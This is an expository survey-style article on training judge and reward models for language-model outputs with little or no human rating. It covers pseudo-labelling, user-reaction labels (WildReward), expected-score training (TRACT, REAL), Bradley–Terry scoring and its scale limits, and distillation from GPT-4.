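# Training judge models to score language-model responses without human ratings

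## Judge models, and what it means to train one without human labels

A judge model is a language model that assesses text written by another language model. It takes a prompt and a response to it, and returns a verdict on how good the response is, usually as a number. The model that wrote the response is called the responder, and the number is called the quality score.

Developers need judge models because people ask chatbots for things that a simple program can't check, such as a letter of condolence. Older automatic measures mostly counted the words a response shared with a reference answer, which is a poor test of accuracy or coherence. Developers have usually hired people to compare responses, then trained a judge to imitate their choices. Some researchers now try to train judges without any human ratings.

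Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg so the yolk stays runny. Response A is "Six minutes, then put it in cold water." Response B is "Great question! Eggs are rich in protein and easy to cook. Boil yours for twelve minutes and enjoy it with toast." B is longer and friendlier, but a good judge ranks A higher because twelve minutes gives a hard yolk.

In pointwise judging, the judge scores each response in a separate run, perhaps giving A 8 out of 9 and B 2. In pairwise judging, it sees both responses and picks the better one. The pairwise question is often easier, but the answer carries less information because one response wins even when both are bad. Lambert makes the same point about human comparisons in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from preferences, noting that the preferred answer is often incorrect and only better than the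 alternative.

Judges also differ in whether they compare the response with a reference answer, meaning one taken to be good. Ye and Ng (2024), in *Self-Judge*, write the prompt as *x*, the response as *y′* and the reference as *y*. A reference-based judge computes its score from all three, while a reference-free judge has only *x* and *y′*. If the response gives twelve minutes as the cooking time for an egg and the reference gives six to seven, the judge only needs to notice that the numbers differ. Without the reference, it needs to have learned how long eggs take to cook. Reference-free judging is harder, but most applications require it because new user questions don't come with reference answers.

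Judges have three main uses. The first is evaluation. For example, a developer runs two versions of a chatbot on the same thousand prompts and compares their average scores, or counts how often one beats the other.

The second use is to supply rewards. A reward model is a judge whose scores are used to train a responder or to select among its responses. In training, the responder writes answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the responder to make high-scoring answers more likely. Selection is simpler and does not change the responder. In best-of-N selection, the responder writes N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

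The third use is to withhold weak responses. In Ye and Ng's method, the system shows a response if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise declines to answer. With a threshold of 5, the user never sees the twelve-minute egg answer. In a variant, *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) has the responder predict the score that a judge would give its own answer. Without running the judge, the responder can then withhold an answer when it expects a low score, or pass a hard prompt to a stronger model. The accuracy of individual scores matters most for this use, because random errors tend to cancel in an average over a thousand prompts, but here each error affects one user.

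To learn any of this, a judge needs training examples labeled with a score for each response or a winner for each pair. A label from a person is called a human rating, and a label from a model or a rule is called a pseudo-label. Self-training starts with an existing language model, called the seed model, and trains it on pseudo-labels that it or an earlier version of it produced. In the egg case, a developer might ask the seed model to score both responses, record a 7 and a 3, and train the model on those scores.

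Training a model on its own scores risks circularity. If the seed model scores B higher for its chatty opening, the training will teach it to keep doing so. The methods therefore add information that the model's unaided judgment lacks. SELF-J, Ye and Ng's method, shows the model a reference answer while it produces the training scores. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) has a model write one response that is meant to be worse, so that the right verdict is known in advance.

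### Why developers avoid human ratings

Cost is the plainest reason to avoid human labels. Lambert describes a fairly small contract for human comparisons as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with much of the early data likely to be discarded. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, he estimates that one preference costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. At those prices, 40,000 comparisons with three human raters each would cost $120,000 to $1.2 million or more, while the same number of model judgments would cost less than $1,200.

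Paying for human ratings does not guarantee that the raters will agree, either. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, asked five people to judge each of about 30,000 candidate lines of dialogue. The raters judged how closely each line matched a professional writer's line in content and style, and whether it was reasonable at that point in the dialogue. In a pilot study, the team also asked which of two lines was more reasonable, but dropped the question. Raters could say whether a line made sense, but struggled to say consistently which of two sensible lines made more sense, and forcing them to choose added noise and lowered agreement.

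Reported agreement between people varies. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data automatically, puts it at close to 80% on a sample of 300 prompts with two responses each. Careful checking raised agreement in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a set of rated responses, where weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two further human reviews of every annotation. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The weighted version counts small differences less than large ones, so these values aren't directly comparable with a plain percentage.

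For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough of these efforts, more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of responses, with three to five raters per pair. The final set of 40,476 comparisons has a weighted kappa of 0.890. Agreement is this high partly because the team kept only the three ratings of each pair that were closest together, and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart. Strict recruitment and quality control surely contributed too.

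Raters can also disagree without either being wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One response says no, and the other calls it an open question. Two annotators chose opposite responses, and more rater training would not obviously settle who was right. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which gathered many ratings for each response to open-ended prompts, found that such splits were common and that judges' scores followed human ratings less closely where people disagreed. Training a judge on pseudo-labels instead of human ratings does not remove this problem, because the judge still returns one number for a response on which reasonable people differ.

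Human ratings also become outdated as responders improve, because each rating applies to a particular response. Suppose raters have taught a judge to prefer an answer that says to cook an egg for six minutes over one that says twelve. The next responder gives two answers that both say six, but only one mentions that an egg straight from the fridge needs longer, a difference no rater ever compared. This is distribution shift, a difference between the prompts and responses a judge trained on and those it has to score. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), on judges for models that handle images as well as text, gives obsolescence as a reason for doing without human preferences, alongside cost. The problem is serious in public collections, whose responses typically come from outdated or mismatched models, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large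 Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

Even new ratings become outdated during use, because training on a judge's scores changes the responder. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the responder moves further and further from the model whose answers the judge learned from. Lambert therefore advises collecting preferences on responses from the current family of models. Pseudo-labels become outdated in the same way, but a developer can regenerate them overnight, while a new round of human ratings requires another contract.

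People also judge some tasks badly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that raters may struggle with very long or complex outputs, in which case their labels are no longer a dependable standard. Experts can judge harder responses. The HelpSteer3 project required relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering work experience for code. Hiring experts raises the cost further, and it works only where there are experts who can follow the response in the time they have.

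Human ratings are still useful. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic ones have little noise but a lot of bias. Different human raters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If a model favors cheerful padding, that bias affects all its labels, and collecting more of them doesn't remove it. Lambert also reports that the leading AI companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that synthetic preferences perform about as well. The companies may know something the studies missed, or the advantage may lie partly in the prompts that come with the ratings.

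### What "without human labels" covers

A judge can be said to train without human labels if no label in its training data records a person's verdict on the response, or pair of responses, that the label belongs to. A judge trained on another model's verdicts meets this definition, however that model learned its standards. A broader definition that ruled out all human influence would exclude every judge, because every language model learns from text that people wrote, and that text includes their opinions about good and bad answers.

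Human judgment can therefore still come in by several routes, most of which the definition permits:

- The seed model may already have trained on human preferences. The Self-Taught Evaluator, which uses no human preferences in its own training loop, starts from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had tuned on them.
- People usually write the prompts. The Self-Taught Evaluator draws its prompts from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Nobody graded an answer, but the users' choice of what to ask decided what the judge would practise on.
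- A reference answer amounts to a statement of what a good response looks like. A person may write it, or a stronger model may, as GPT-4 did for SELF-J.
- Somebody writes the scoring criteria. The instructions that Ye and Ng give their scoring models name helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Whether eight words about an egg deserve a lower mark for lack of detail is a human decision, made once and applied to every response.
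- A stronger model may provide the scores. The builders of two well-known preference collections, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 in place of raters. GPT-4 had itself trained on human preferences, so its labels pass on a version of them, along with its own mistakes.
- A small labelled set may help to choose settings. SELF-J's recipe calls for 150 responses with human scores, used to fix one weight in a formula and not to train the judge. In the experiments GPT-4 stood in for the people here as well.
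- Users react to responses in ordinary conversation. They thank the chatbot, complain or correct it, and a developer can turn those reactions into labels.

The first five routes affect the labels or the judge only indirectly. A settings set with real human scores comes closer to human labeling because it contains verdicts on particular responses, though they never become training labels. A paper that uses one can fairly claim to have trained its judge without human labels, but not to have built it without any. It is harder to decide whether users' reactions count as human labels.

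### WildReward: labels from users' reactions

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on the messages WildChat users sent after receiving a response. If the person with the hard-boiled egg replies "I said runny", that message is evidence about response B, obtained without paying an annotator.

Such evidence is scarce. The team had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no view of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive, since satisfied people mostly just move on. For the full data set, the same model sorted messages into five levels: outright rejection, correction of an error, unclear, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The team dropped the messages that remained unclear and numbered the other levels 1 to 4, which left 186,000 labelled responses.

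The judge learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about a response: is its label above 1, above 2, above 3? Its score is one plus the three probabilities,

R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3).

The six-minute answer scores 3.2 if its probabilities are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.4. The twelve-minute answer scores 1.9 if its probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The method uses the order of the levels without assuming that the steps between them are equal. Because every response is labeled on the same scale, training doesn't require pairs.

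Turning users' reactions into training labels took a lot of processing, including two repairs. One rule relabeled unclear messages as positive if they closely resembled a positive message by the same user within two turns, which added about 12,310 examples. The other repair was needed because users complain when a chatbot declines a dangerous request, even if declining was right. The team had gpt-oss-120b look for such cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the total. Without this step, the smaller of the team's two judges seems to have simply learned to mark refusals down. Its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on sensitive prompts where the refusal was the better response, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts where the helpful answer was better.

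The finished judge's results varied by test. Its larger version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore style and length and pick the accurate response. The best of eight conventional reward models, some of them with 70 billion parameters, scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users object to long wrong answers, which is plausible. On RewardBench, an older and broader test, the same judge scored 86.0%, lower than seven of the eight conventional models. It came fifth of nine on a test of agreement with human preferences, a modest result for a judge that learned from human reactions. With the amount of data held constant, judges trained on data from ten times as many people did better.

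Used as a reward model, the judge raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, raised it to 60.4. The judge's gain depended on scoring fresh responses from Llama throughout training. When the team instead scored one batch of responses before training, the average reached only 58.6.

By the definition above, WildReward does use human labels. A user who writes "you calculated the last step wrong" has given a verdict on that response, and the training label records it. The method avoids hired raters and preference pairs, as Peng and colleagues claim. But some of its labels are not human verdicts. Those added by the similarity rule are guesses from neighbouring messages. And when a message is unclear, the instructions to gpt-oss-120b allow it to look at the response itself and mark it 4 on the five-level scale if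 it is good and 1 if it is poor. Those labels are a model's opinion of the response, though they are treated as user feedback. WildReward's labels are therefore mostly human in origin, with a language model converting users' messages into scores and sometimes judging the responses itself.

### GRAM-R²: a labelled start, then unlabelled pairs

In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) present a pairwise judge that writes out its reasons before naming the better response. They describe the method as self-training on unlabelled data, but it uses that data only in its later stages.

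The first step trains a helper model on about 40,500 comparisons from HelpSteer3, which took 6,400 raters to make, and on the raters' written feedback. Given a pair of responses and the winner, the helper writes several justifications. The system keeps the one that is likely given that pair but unlikely on its own, which filters out boilerplate that would fit any comparison. In the second step, the helper writes justifications for a million preference-labeled pairs from public collections, and the judge trains on the result.

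Self-training begins only then. In each of three rounds, the judge picks winners for half a million unlabelled pairs built from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The helper explains the picks, and the judge trains again on all the data so far. To limit the spread of errors, the system takes a majority vote over several runs and drops picks that fall below a confidence threshold. This filters out picks the judge is unsure of, but not mistakes it makes confidently every time. After the three rounds, the judge trains one last time on HelpSteer3, using its human ratings.

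The 8-billion-parameter version of GRAM-R² reached 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. An ordinary judge of the same size and type, trained on the same labelled pairs, got 79.2% and 76.9%. The whole gap can't be credited to unlabelled data, because GRAM-R² also had the written justifications. The team's test of scale also suggests this, since most of the improvement came within the first 1.5 million training examples, a total that can include the million labelled pairs.

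GRAM-R² fails the definition more clearly than WildReward does, because people rated the pairs it trained on first and last. The self-training rounds would meet the definition on their own, since no person judged the Stack Exchange pairs. But the model that labelled those pairs had learned its preferences from a million labelled comparisons, and the model that explained them had learned how to argue from human raters. The pseudo-labels extend those preferences to new text, but they aren't evidence that a judge could have learned the preferences without starting from labelled data.

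## How a language model produces a score, and what the number means

Given a prompt and a response to judge, a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character such as a digit. Developers can get a quality score by letting the model write a rating, or by averaging all the ratings it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. They can also replace the model's last layer with one that outputs a number directly.

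### Written ratings and expected scores

Suppose a prompt asks a judge to rate the six-minute egg answer from 1 to 9. The nine digits are the rating tokens. The judge gives a probability of 0.40 to 6, 0.35 to 7 and 0.25 to 9. If it writes its most likely rating, the score is 6. The expected score instead weights each rating by its probability:

0.40 × 6 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.25 × 9 = 7.1

The score is ŷ = Σ k · p(k), where p(k) is the probability of rating k, rescaled so that the rating tokens' probabilities sum to 1. SELF-J computes its scores this way. The method only works if the developer can see the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

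Which number is better depends on what a mistake costs. If only an exact match counts, 6 is the best guess, because it is right 40% of the time. If large misses cost more than small ones, 7.1 is better. For any guess v, the average squared error is

(v − 7.1)² + 1.39

where 1.39 is the variance of the ratings, which stays the same whatever the guess. Guessing 6 gives 2.60, guessing 7 gives 1.40, and guessing 7.1 gives the minimum of 1.39. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, prove that the expected value also maximises Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line and is a common test of judges. Both results assume that the probabilities are right. If no sensible reader would give the egg answer a 9, the 0.25 on that rating pulls the score up for no good reason.

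The expected score usually works better in practice too. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared it with the most likely score across four judges and several ways of asking, and the expected score did better in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses one at a time without writing any reasoning, switching from the most likely score to the expected score raised its accuracy at picking the better response on RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3%. Much of the difference comes from ties. Llama's most likely score was the same for both responses in 35% of comparisons, and in those cases the expected score still had an accuracy of 69%.

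A developer can also have the judge write out its reasoning before the rating. In the same experiments, the judges did better without this step in 30 of 40 comparisons where they gave scores. Reasoning narrowed the spread of the ratings. When GPT-4o scored one response at a time, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is probably because once a judge has written "the answer ignores eggs straight from the fridge", the rating follows from that remark, and the probabilities no longer reflect other assessments it might have written.

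Training can reverse this result, at least for pairwise judging. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model to name the better of two responses, either immediately or after reasoning. Its average score over three benchmarks was 77.6 without reasoning and 84.2 with it. Reasoning can take hundreds of tokens per judgment, so the paper also introduced a version that reasons only when its immediate answer is uncertain. That version scored 84.3 and used 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning every time.

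### Training on ratings as numbers

To improve a judge's ratings, a developer needs a loss, which is a formula for how wrong the judge is, and examples with target ratings. The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy, −log p(y\*), which depends only on p(y\*), the probability the judge assigns to the token for the target rating y\*.

Suppose the target is 7, and two judges each give it a probability of 0.40. One puts the remaining 0.60 on 6 and the other puts it on 1. Cross-entropy is 0.92 for both, but their expected scores are 6.4 and 3.4, with squared errors of 0.36 and 12.96. This would matter less with unlimited data, because cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, which also makes the expected score correct. With limited data, a judge always puts some probability in the wrong place, and cross-entropy doesn't penalize it more for putting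 that probability far from the target.

Regression-aware training puts the squared error of the expected score into the loss. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, combined it with written reasoning. Their loss for one example is

λ(ŷ − y\*)² − log p(s, y\* | x)

where x is the material to judge, s is the reasoning and λ sets the weight of the squared error. The second term is ordinary cross-entropy, which teaches the judge to write the reasoning and the rating. Squared error alone would be a poor teacher of the ratings' spread, since a judge that splits its probability evenly between 5 and 9 has a perfect expected score when the target is 7.

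TRACT trains a judge in two stages. The first trains the seed model on reasoning and scores written by GPT-4. The resulting model then writes its own reasoning and score for every training example, and the second stage trains a fresh copy of the seed model on that reasoning paired with GPT-4's original scores. The second stage matters because a judge in use has to rely on its own reasoning. After the first stage, the judge's typical error on the training examples was 0.12 points with GPT-4's reasoning but 0.63 with its own. After the second stage, it was 0.45 with either the reasoning it had trained on or reasoning it had just written.

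The table gives average Pearson correlations with the reference scores on four test sets, for judges built from Mistral-7B.

| Loss | Reasoning used in training | Score taken from | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Written rating | 0.557 |
| Cross-entropy | Model's own | Written rating | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | Model's own | Expected score | 0.617 |
| Squared error only | None | Expected score | 0.623 |
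| Squared error and cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Expected score | 0.556 |
| Squared error and cross-entropy (TRACT) | Model's own | Expected score | 0.650 |

Prometheus-2-7B, an earlier judge of the same size with more training data, reached 0.591. The new loss accounts for only part of TRACT's lead. For a judge trained on its own reasoning, switching from the written rating to the expected score added 0.096, and changing the loss added another 0.033. When the judge was trained on GPT-4's reasoning instead, the new loss gave no improvement over the standard method.

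REAL uses reinforcement learning. The judge writes several pieces of reasoning for each example, and training favors those that lead to an expected score near the target. In Zhang and colleagues' own runs with Mistral-7B, the average correlation was 0.679 with REAL, 0.632 with TRACT, and 0.641 with a reward for exact matches only. An exact-match reward treats two pieces of reasoning alike if both lead to the right rating, even if the judge gives that rating a 90% probability after one and 80% after the other.

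Both methods used the Feedback Collection for training, about 100,000 examples in which GPT-4 wrote the responses, the reasoning and the scores, so they were already learning from pseudo-labels. The loss is calculated the same way whether the number y\* comes from a person, GPT-4 or the seed model. Any consistent bias in the labels still carries over to the judge, and the tests may not reveal it, because a constant error doesn't change the correlation and some of the reference scores also came from GPT-4.

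### A single output and the Bradley–Terry model

A judge can also produce a score without rating tokens. Before a language model computes token probabilities, it condenses the text into a long list of internal numbers. A developer can replace the model's last layer with one that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is the score, and it can be any number, such as −3.2 or 41.

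Such judges are fast because they generate no text. Wu and colleagues found that existing single-output judges did better than reasoning judges on the easy comparisons in RM-Bench and worse on the hard ones. Single-output judges can still be very good overall. Skywork-Reward-V2, which is built on the same 8-billion-parameter model as Wu's judge, averaged 83.2 on the three benchmarks. However, it was trained on 20 million annotations, compared with 20,000 for Wu's judge.

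Developers usually train these judges on pairs, with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = e^r(x, A) / (e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If the six-minute answer scores 1.5 and the twelve-minute answer scores −0.5, the difference is 2 and the probability that the six-minute answer is preferred is 0.88. The training loss is −log P(preferred response over the other). It is 0.13 if the six-minute answer is labeled as preferred and 2.13 if the other is, so training mostly corrects pairs that the judge ranks in the wrong order. As with squared error, the label can come from a person or a model.

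According to Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the formula assumes that each response has a fixed true value, that each rater sees it with some personal bias, and that the difference between a rater's biases toward two responses follows a particular bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution. Chatbot league tables use the same formula with far more data. One had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 chatbots, while each response in a judge's training set is typically compared only once. The judge therefore has to learn which features of a response make people prefer it, and apply that to responses nobody has compared.

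The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x leaves that difference alone:

(r(x, A) + C(x)) − (r(x, B) + C(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

With C(x) = 100, the egg answers score 101.5 and 99.5, and the predicted preference is still 0.88. The loss doesn't change either, so the training data doesn't determine the constant. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt.

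This limits how the scores can be used. Best-of-N selection is safe because it only compares responses to the same prompt. Comparing two chatbots' average scores on the same thousand prompts is also safe, since each prompt's constant appears once in each average and cancels. A fixed threshold for withholding weak responses is unreliable because it applies the same cutoff to different prompts. If a condolence letter scores 2 and the egg answer scores 1.5, the letter may still be the worse response. Combining several judges by taking the lowest or middle score fails for the same reason, so *Helping or Herding?* adds a penalty that pulls scores toward zero.

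In practice, scores for different prompts can diverge only so far, because one network produces them all and similar texts tend to get similar scores. Comparing responses to different prompts would put the scores on a common scale, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. But the comparisons have to link all the kinds of text the judge will score. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that if the training data compares poems only with poems and code only with code, it provides no basis for comparing a poem with a program.

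### The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model

One response to these problems is to train on pairs but keep the judge on a rating scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a judge that does this, the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model. It gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, stopping there because common models write 10 as more than one token. For a pair, it computes the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

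P(A over B) = Σ p_A(k) · P(B's rating is below k)

If the egg answer has probabilities of 0.40 for a score of 6, 0.35 for 7 and 0.25 for 9, and a rival has 0.50 for 5 and 0.50 for 7, the egg answer scores higher with probability 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625. Training maximizes the probability that the preferred response scores higher. In use, the judge reports the expected score.

The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 over four benchmarks, against 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best of the earlier judges in the comparison. Training the same underlying model with the Bradley–Terry loss instead of the new loss lowered its results by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Using the most likely rating instead of the expected score lowered them much more, by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because of ties.

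Even when the judge scores responses from 1 to 9, as a human rater might, the loss still depends only on which response wins, so training pushes the preferred response toward 9 and the other toward 1, even when both are good. The team therefore added labels that mark each response as bad (1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9). The labels made the scores more meaningful and barely changed the average on the benchmarks, which fell from 74.2 to 73.9. Expected calibration error, the typical gap between how confident a judge is and how often it is right, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. Experts also picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. The judge trained without quality labels mostly scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5, and adding the labels moved them into the top and bottom bands. The judge's prompt defines the same three bands, which may explain why its scores roughly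 followed the scale even without the labels.

The main version was trained on 130,000 examples, mostly from public preference collections, including UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. GPT-4o supplied most of the quality labels, and people downgraded incorrect answers in mathematics and code. Six human experts labeled the responses for a separate role-play experiment. Models could have supplied all of these labels without any change to the loss, but the quality bands would then reflect how a model rates quality.

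### Why comparisons alone can't fix a human rating scale

The problem with the constant is part of a more general argument. Suppose a developer wants a judge that gives a 7 to the responses a human rater would give a 7, but has only comparisons to train it on.

1. Each training example records which of two responses is better, and nothing about how good either one is.
2. The loss therefore depends on the scores only through the preferences they predict.
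3. Different sets of scores can predict exactly the same preferences.
4. Some of those sets disagree about what a person would rate a response. One might put an egg answer at 8 and another at 3.
5. So comparisons, however many there are, can't show which set matches the human scale.

The third step is mathematical, and how much it leaves undetermined depends on the model of preferences. Bradley–Terry fixes the differences between scores but not the constants that can be added to them. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model that also learns how much opinions of each response vary. They prove that multiplying all the scores and their spreads by the same positive number also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. If only the order of the responses matters, the scores can be transformed in any way that preserves that order.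 *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) takes this last view and concludes that pairwise data determines neither the zero point of a scale nor the distances along it.

A difference of 1 between two Bradley–Terry scores always means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. This measures how reliably people choose one response over another, which is different from how many rating points separate them. If two copies of a good answer differ only by a typo, nearly everyone would choose the clean copy, so the formula puts the scores far apart, yet a person rating them separately might give both an 8. Comparing responses across prompts doesn't solve this. It can replace the separate constants with one shared constant, but someone still has to decide the lowest score that counts as good.

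Under this argument, a judge could still learn the scale from something other than comparisons. A seed model's training data includes many reviews and marked essays, so the model may already have learned roughly what 7 out of 9 means. That knowledge is an anchor, which is any information that ties scores to fixed points on a scale.

A simple way to give a score of zero a meaning is to let raters reject every response on offer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) treats rejection as an extra option with a score of zero. A response's score is then the logarithm of a ratio, the chance that it is chosen divided by the chance that every response is rejected, so a positive score means "acceptable for this prompt". This addresses a weakness of best-of-N selection, which can return the least bad of N bad responses. In the paper's experiment on film-review sentiment, the number of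 unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32, and a version that could decline to answer cut such failures by 70%. A score of 2 still doesn't correspond to any particular human rating.

Two fixed points are enough to set a whole scale, given some assumptions. Fang and colleagues assume that opinions of a response follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an unknown mean and spread. They add labels for whether the response clears a low threshold and a high one. Suppose 98% of opinions put the egg answer above 4 and 69% put it above 7. On a bell curve, 4 is then two standard deviations below the mean, and 7 is half a standard deviation below it. The three rating points between them span one and a half standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 8.

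This gives the scale a definite meaning, but not necessarily one based on human judgment. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the threshold labels from other reward models and from language-model judges, and set the thresholds so that fixed shares of the training responses fell below them. A score above the high threshold therefore means that the response is among the better ones in this collection, according to another model. The same mathematics would give a scale based on human judgment if the labels came from people and the thresholds were ones people understood.

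Direct human ratings are the most obvious anchor for scores. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), on judging paintings, fits scores to experts' comparisons, which supply fine distinctions. To keep the scale in place, it also penalises any score that strays from the experts' median rating for that painting. It then converts the results to a scale from 1 to 5.

A judge can also score responses against written criteria. Chiang and colleagues argue that a score from a judge like TRACT can be interpreted by itself because it corresponds to a description in the scoring guide, while a score learned from pairs can be interpreted only by comparison with another score for the same prompt. That is an advantage, but a judge can apply a description such as "mostly accurate, with minor omissions" more strictly than people do. A developer can correct for this afterwards by fitting the judge's scores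 to a small set of human ratings, but a single correction only works if the error is similar across prompts. If a judge's scores are two points too low for condolence letters and two points too high for answers to cooking questions, adding the same number to every score can't correct both errors.

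## Scores assigned by a language model

A judge's training scores can come from a stronger model, an approach known as distillation, or from the responder rating its own work.

### Distillation from a stronger model

In 2023 the scores usually came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 was expensive to use as a judge, and OpenAI could change it without notice, so many researchers trained smaller models to imitate it, often starting from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

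Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, trained a judge called Auto-J on judgments from GPT-4. They sorted prompts into 58 kinds, such as planning a trip or summarizing a text, and wrote 332 criteria for judging the responses. GPT-4 used the criteria to compare pairs of responses and explained its choices. For single responses, GPT-4 wrote one critique with the criteria and one without, then combined the two and gave a rating. The training set was small, with 3,436 comparisons and 960 ratings. The team left the criteria out of Auto-J's prompt, so it had to learn them from GPT-4's critiques.

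Most of the comparisons used pairs of responses for which people had already chosen a winner, and the team discarded any pair on which GPT-4 contradicted that choice, so Auto-J's training data depended on human judgment as well as GPT-4's. On 1,392 test comparisons, Auto-J agreed with people 55% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4 and 43% for ChatGPT. These figures are better than they look, because the test allowed ties and counted a verdict only if the judge repeated it when the two responses were swapped.

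Auto-J's critiques could still contain careless errors. One response recommended grilling salmon for 5–7 minutes on the first side and 3–4 on the second. Auto-J wrote that the response gave no specific cooking times, then quoted those times, and rated the response 5.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) worked on a much larger scale in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts, had four models answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score all 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For consistency, they had GPT-4 score the four responses to each prompt together. It also gave a reason for each score. They averaged the four scores for each response and used the averages to train UltraRM, a single-output judge.

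The main version of UltraRM also trained on three collections of human preferences. Averaged over four test sets, it picked the response people preferred in 71.0% of comparisons, while a version trained only on GPT-4's scores did so in 66.8%. The human data raised accuracy by 4.3 to 7.2 points on the three test sets that came from the same sources as that data. It made almost no difference on the fourth, which neither version had trained on and where the two versions scored 65.2% and 65.1%. UltraRM seems to have learned mostly the preferences of particular groups of raters from the human data.

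In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write five responses to each prompt, one to fit each score from 1 to 5, instead of scoring existing responses. GPT-4 also wrote feedback to justify each score. The team wrote 50 scoring guides by hand, and GPT-4 expanded them to 1,000 and wrote 20 prompts for each. The resulting 100,000 examples form the Feedback Collection, which TRACT and REAL later reused. GPT-4 also wrote a reference answer for every prompt, and the trained judge, Prometheus, takes both the guide and the reference answer as input when it scores a response.

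On test examples with unfamiliar scoring guides, scores from the smaller version of Prometheus had a correlation of 0.847 with GPT-4's. Training without the scoring guide lowered this to 0.745, and training without the reference answer lowered it the most, to 0.626.

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.897 between Prometheus's scores and those of human raters, slightly above GPT-4's 0.882. That figure comes from 45 examples, none of them about code or mathematics. The 45 examples probably make Prometheus look better than it is, because on two larger sets of ordinary chatbot prompts its scores correlated with GPT-4's at only about 0.47, while GPT-4's own scores from repeated runs correlated at above 0.9.

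*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested Auto-J, Prometheus and two similar judges on one another's test sets. Prometheus, which had learned to score one response at a time, was right only 25% of the time when it had to compare two responses directly on another judge's test. Scoring the two separately and comparing the results raised this to 54%. The study also included pairs in which the wrong answer was more fluent or longer than the right one. On these, the four judges picked the right answer 17% to 47% of the time, depending on the judge and the type of pair, which is worse than chance. GPT-4 picked it 64% to 77% of the time.

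Huang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training turns a language model into a classifier for one type of data. To check, they trained DeBERTa, a small model that can't write text, on the same data. It came close to or outscored the published judges on three of the four judges' own tests. All four judges were built on models that are weak by today's standards, so judges built on newer models may generalize better.

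A more basic limit of distillation is that it requires a stronger model to copy, which the developer of the strongest model does not have.

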